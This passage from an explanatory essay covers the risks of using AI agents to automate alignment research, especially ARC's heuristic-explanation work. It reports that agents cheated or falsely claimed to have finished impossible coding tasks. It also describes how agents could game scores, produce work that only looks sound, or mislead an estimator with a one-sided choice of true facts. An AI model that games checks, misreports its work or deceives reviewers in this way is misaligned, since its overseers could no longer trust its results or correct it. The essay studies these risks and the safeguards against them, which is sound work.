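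A related worry is that conceptual work by AI systems may look better than it is. Christiano thinks it may remain "slop", optimised for short-term performance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen even if the agents have no hidden goals. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people systematically misjudge them. One example is deciding what a test of honesty implies about a much more capable model. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake on such tasks and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback may remove only those 90, so the reviewers find nothing wrong even though the other ten remain.

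Agents already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but researchers can detect the problem in these tests only because they know the tasks are impossible, and nobody knows in advance whether an open research question can be answered.

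Anthropic replies that if experiments take few resources, agents may make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that work. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because they test methods on a benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgement. Both replies are reasonable where a good score exists. For ARC, they apply to the search for more accurate estimates on random networks, but not to the question of what an explanation of a trained network should be.

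Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If agents with the same blind spot ran all ten, the chance could be close to 10%. The first figure relies on the presumption of independence, here applied to studies instead of neurons. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated studies to be more correlated than human ones because the agents share weights and training data. Using models from several developers would help, but probably not enough, since these models learn from much of the same text.

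Most sciences correct such mistakes over time. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might not discover the mistake until a dangerous model is released.

People may also not understand machine-made theory quickly enough to use it. Computer-checked proofs partly solve this, because people can rely on a proof without following every line, but they still have to understand the statement it proves and why that statement matters for safety. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow, though this could exclude some of the strangest and most useful ideas.

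Finally, a misaligned agent might deliberately supply a flawed explanation. It wouldn't have to state anything false, because a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead ARC's estimator, which is not required to check the advice it receives. The main defence is that ARC's plan uses gradient descent to find the explanation, so no agent chooses which facts to include. That defence is lost if an agent writes the code for the search or the score and nobody examines it closely. Chen and colleagues say their own agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they recommend testing monitoring systems against simulated misaligned agents. There seems to be no such test yet for heuristic explanations.

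### What each hand-over needs

Before agents begin to search, the people who defined the score should try to game it themselves, or have other agents try. They should also assume they will miss something, as Wen and colleagues did, so the final test has to be one the agents can't query. In the August study, the operating system kept the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach, which is much safer than a server that returns a score for every guess. For an estimator, the hidden test should include networks of different widths and depths, so that a constant fitted to one shape doesn't pass as a general method.

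Whoever checks a result from the search needs to know what the agent did as well as its score. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, then locked the text so that the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if an important detail was missing or different. This worked at a scale no human team could have managed, but the reviewer and the agents were again the same model. Using a reviewer model from another developer and having people check a random sample would make shared mistakes less likely to go unnoticed.

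Interpretation needs a stricter standard than whether the write-up is readable. One reasonable test is whether a person who has studied the estimator can predict where it will fail before anyone runs it there, such as the depth at which it becomes less accurate than sampling.

Before applying a method to a real system, someone has to test it again at that scale, as the trial on Sonnet 4 showed. Someone also has to judge how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other. In the later stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents write most of the safety assessment, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. This is only safe if the reviewers can still reject an assessment on their own judgment. If they have to ask the agents whether its central argument is sound, they have handed the agents the decision to release the model as well as the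 research.
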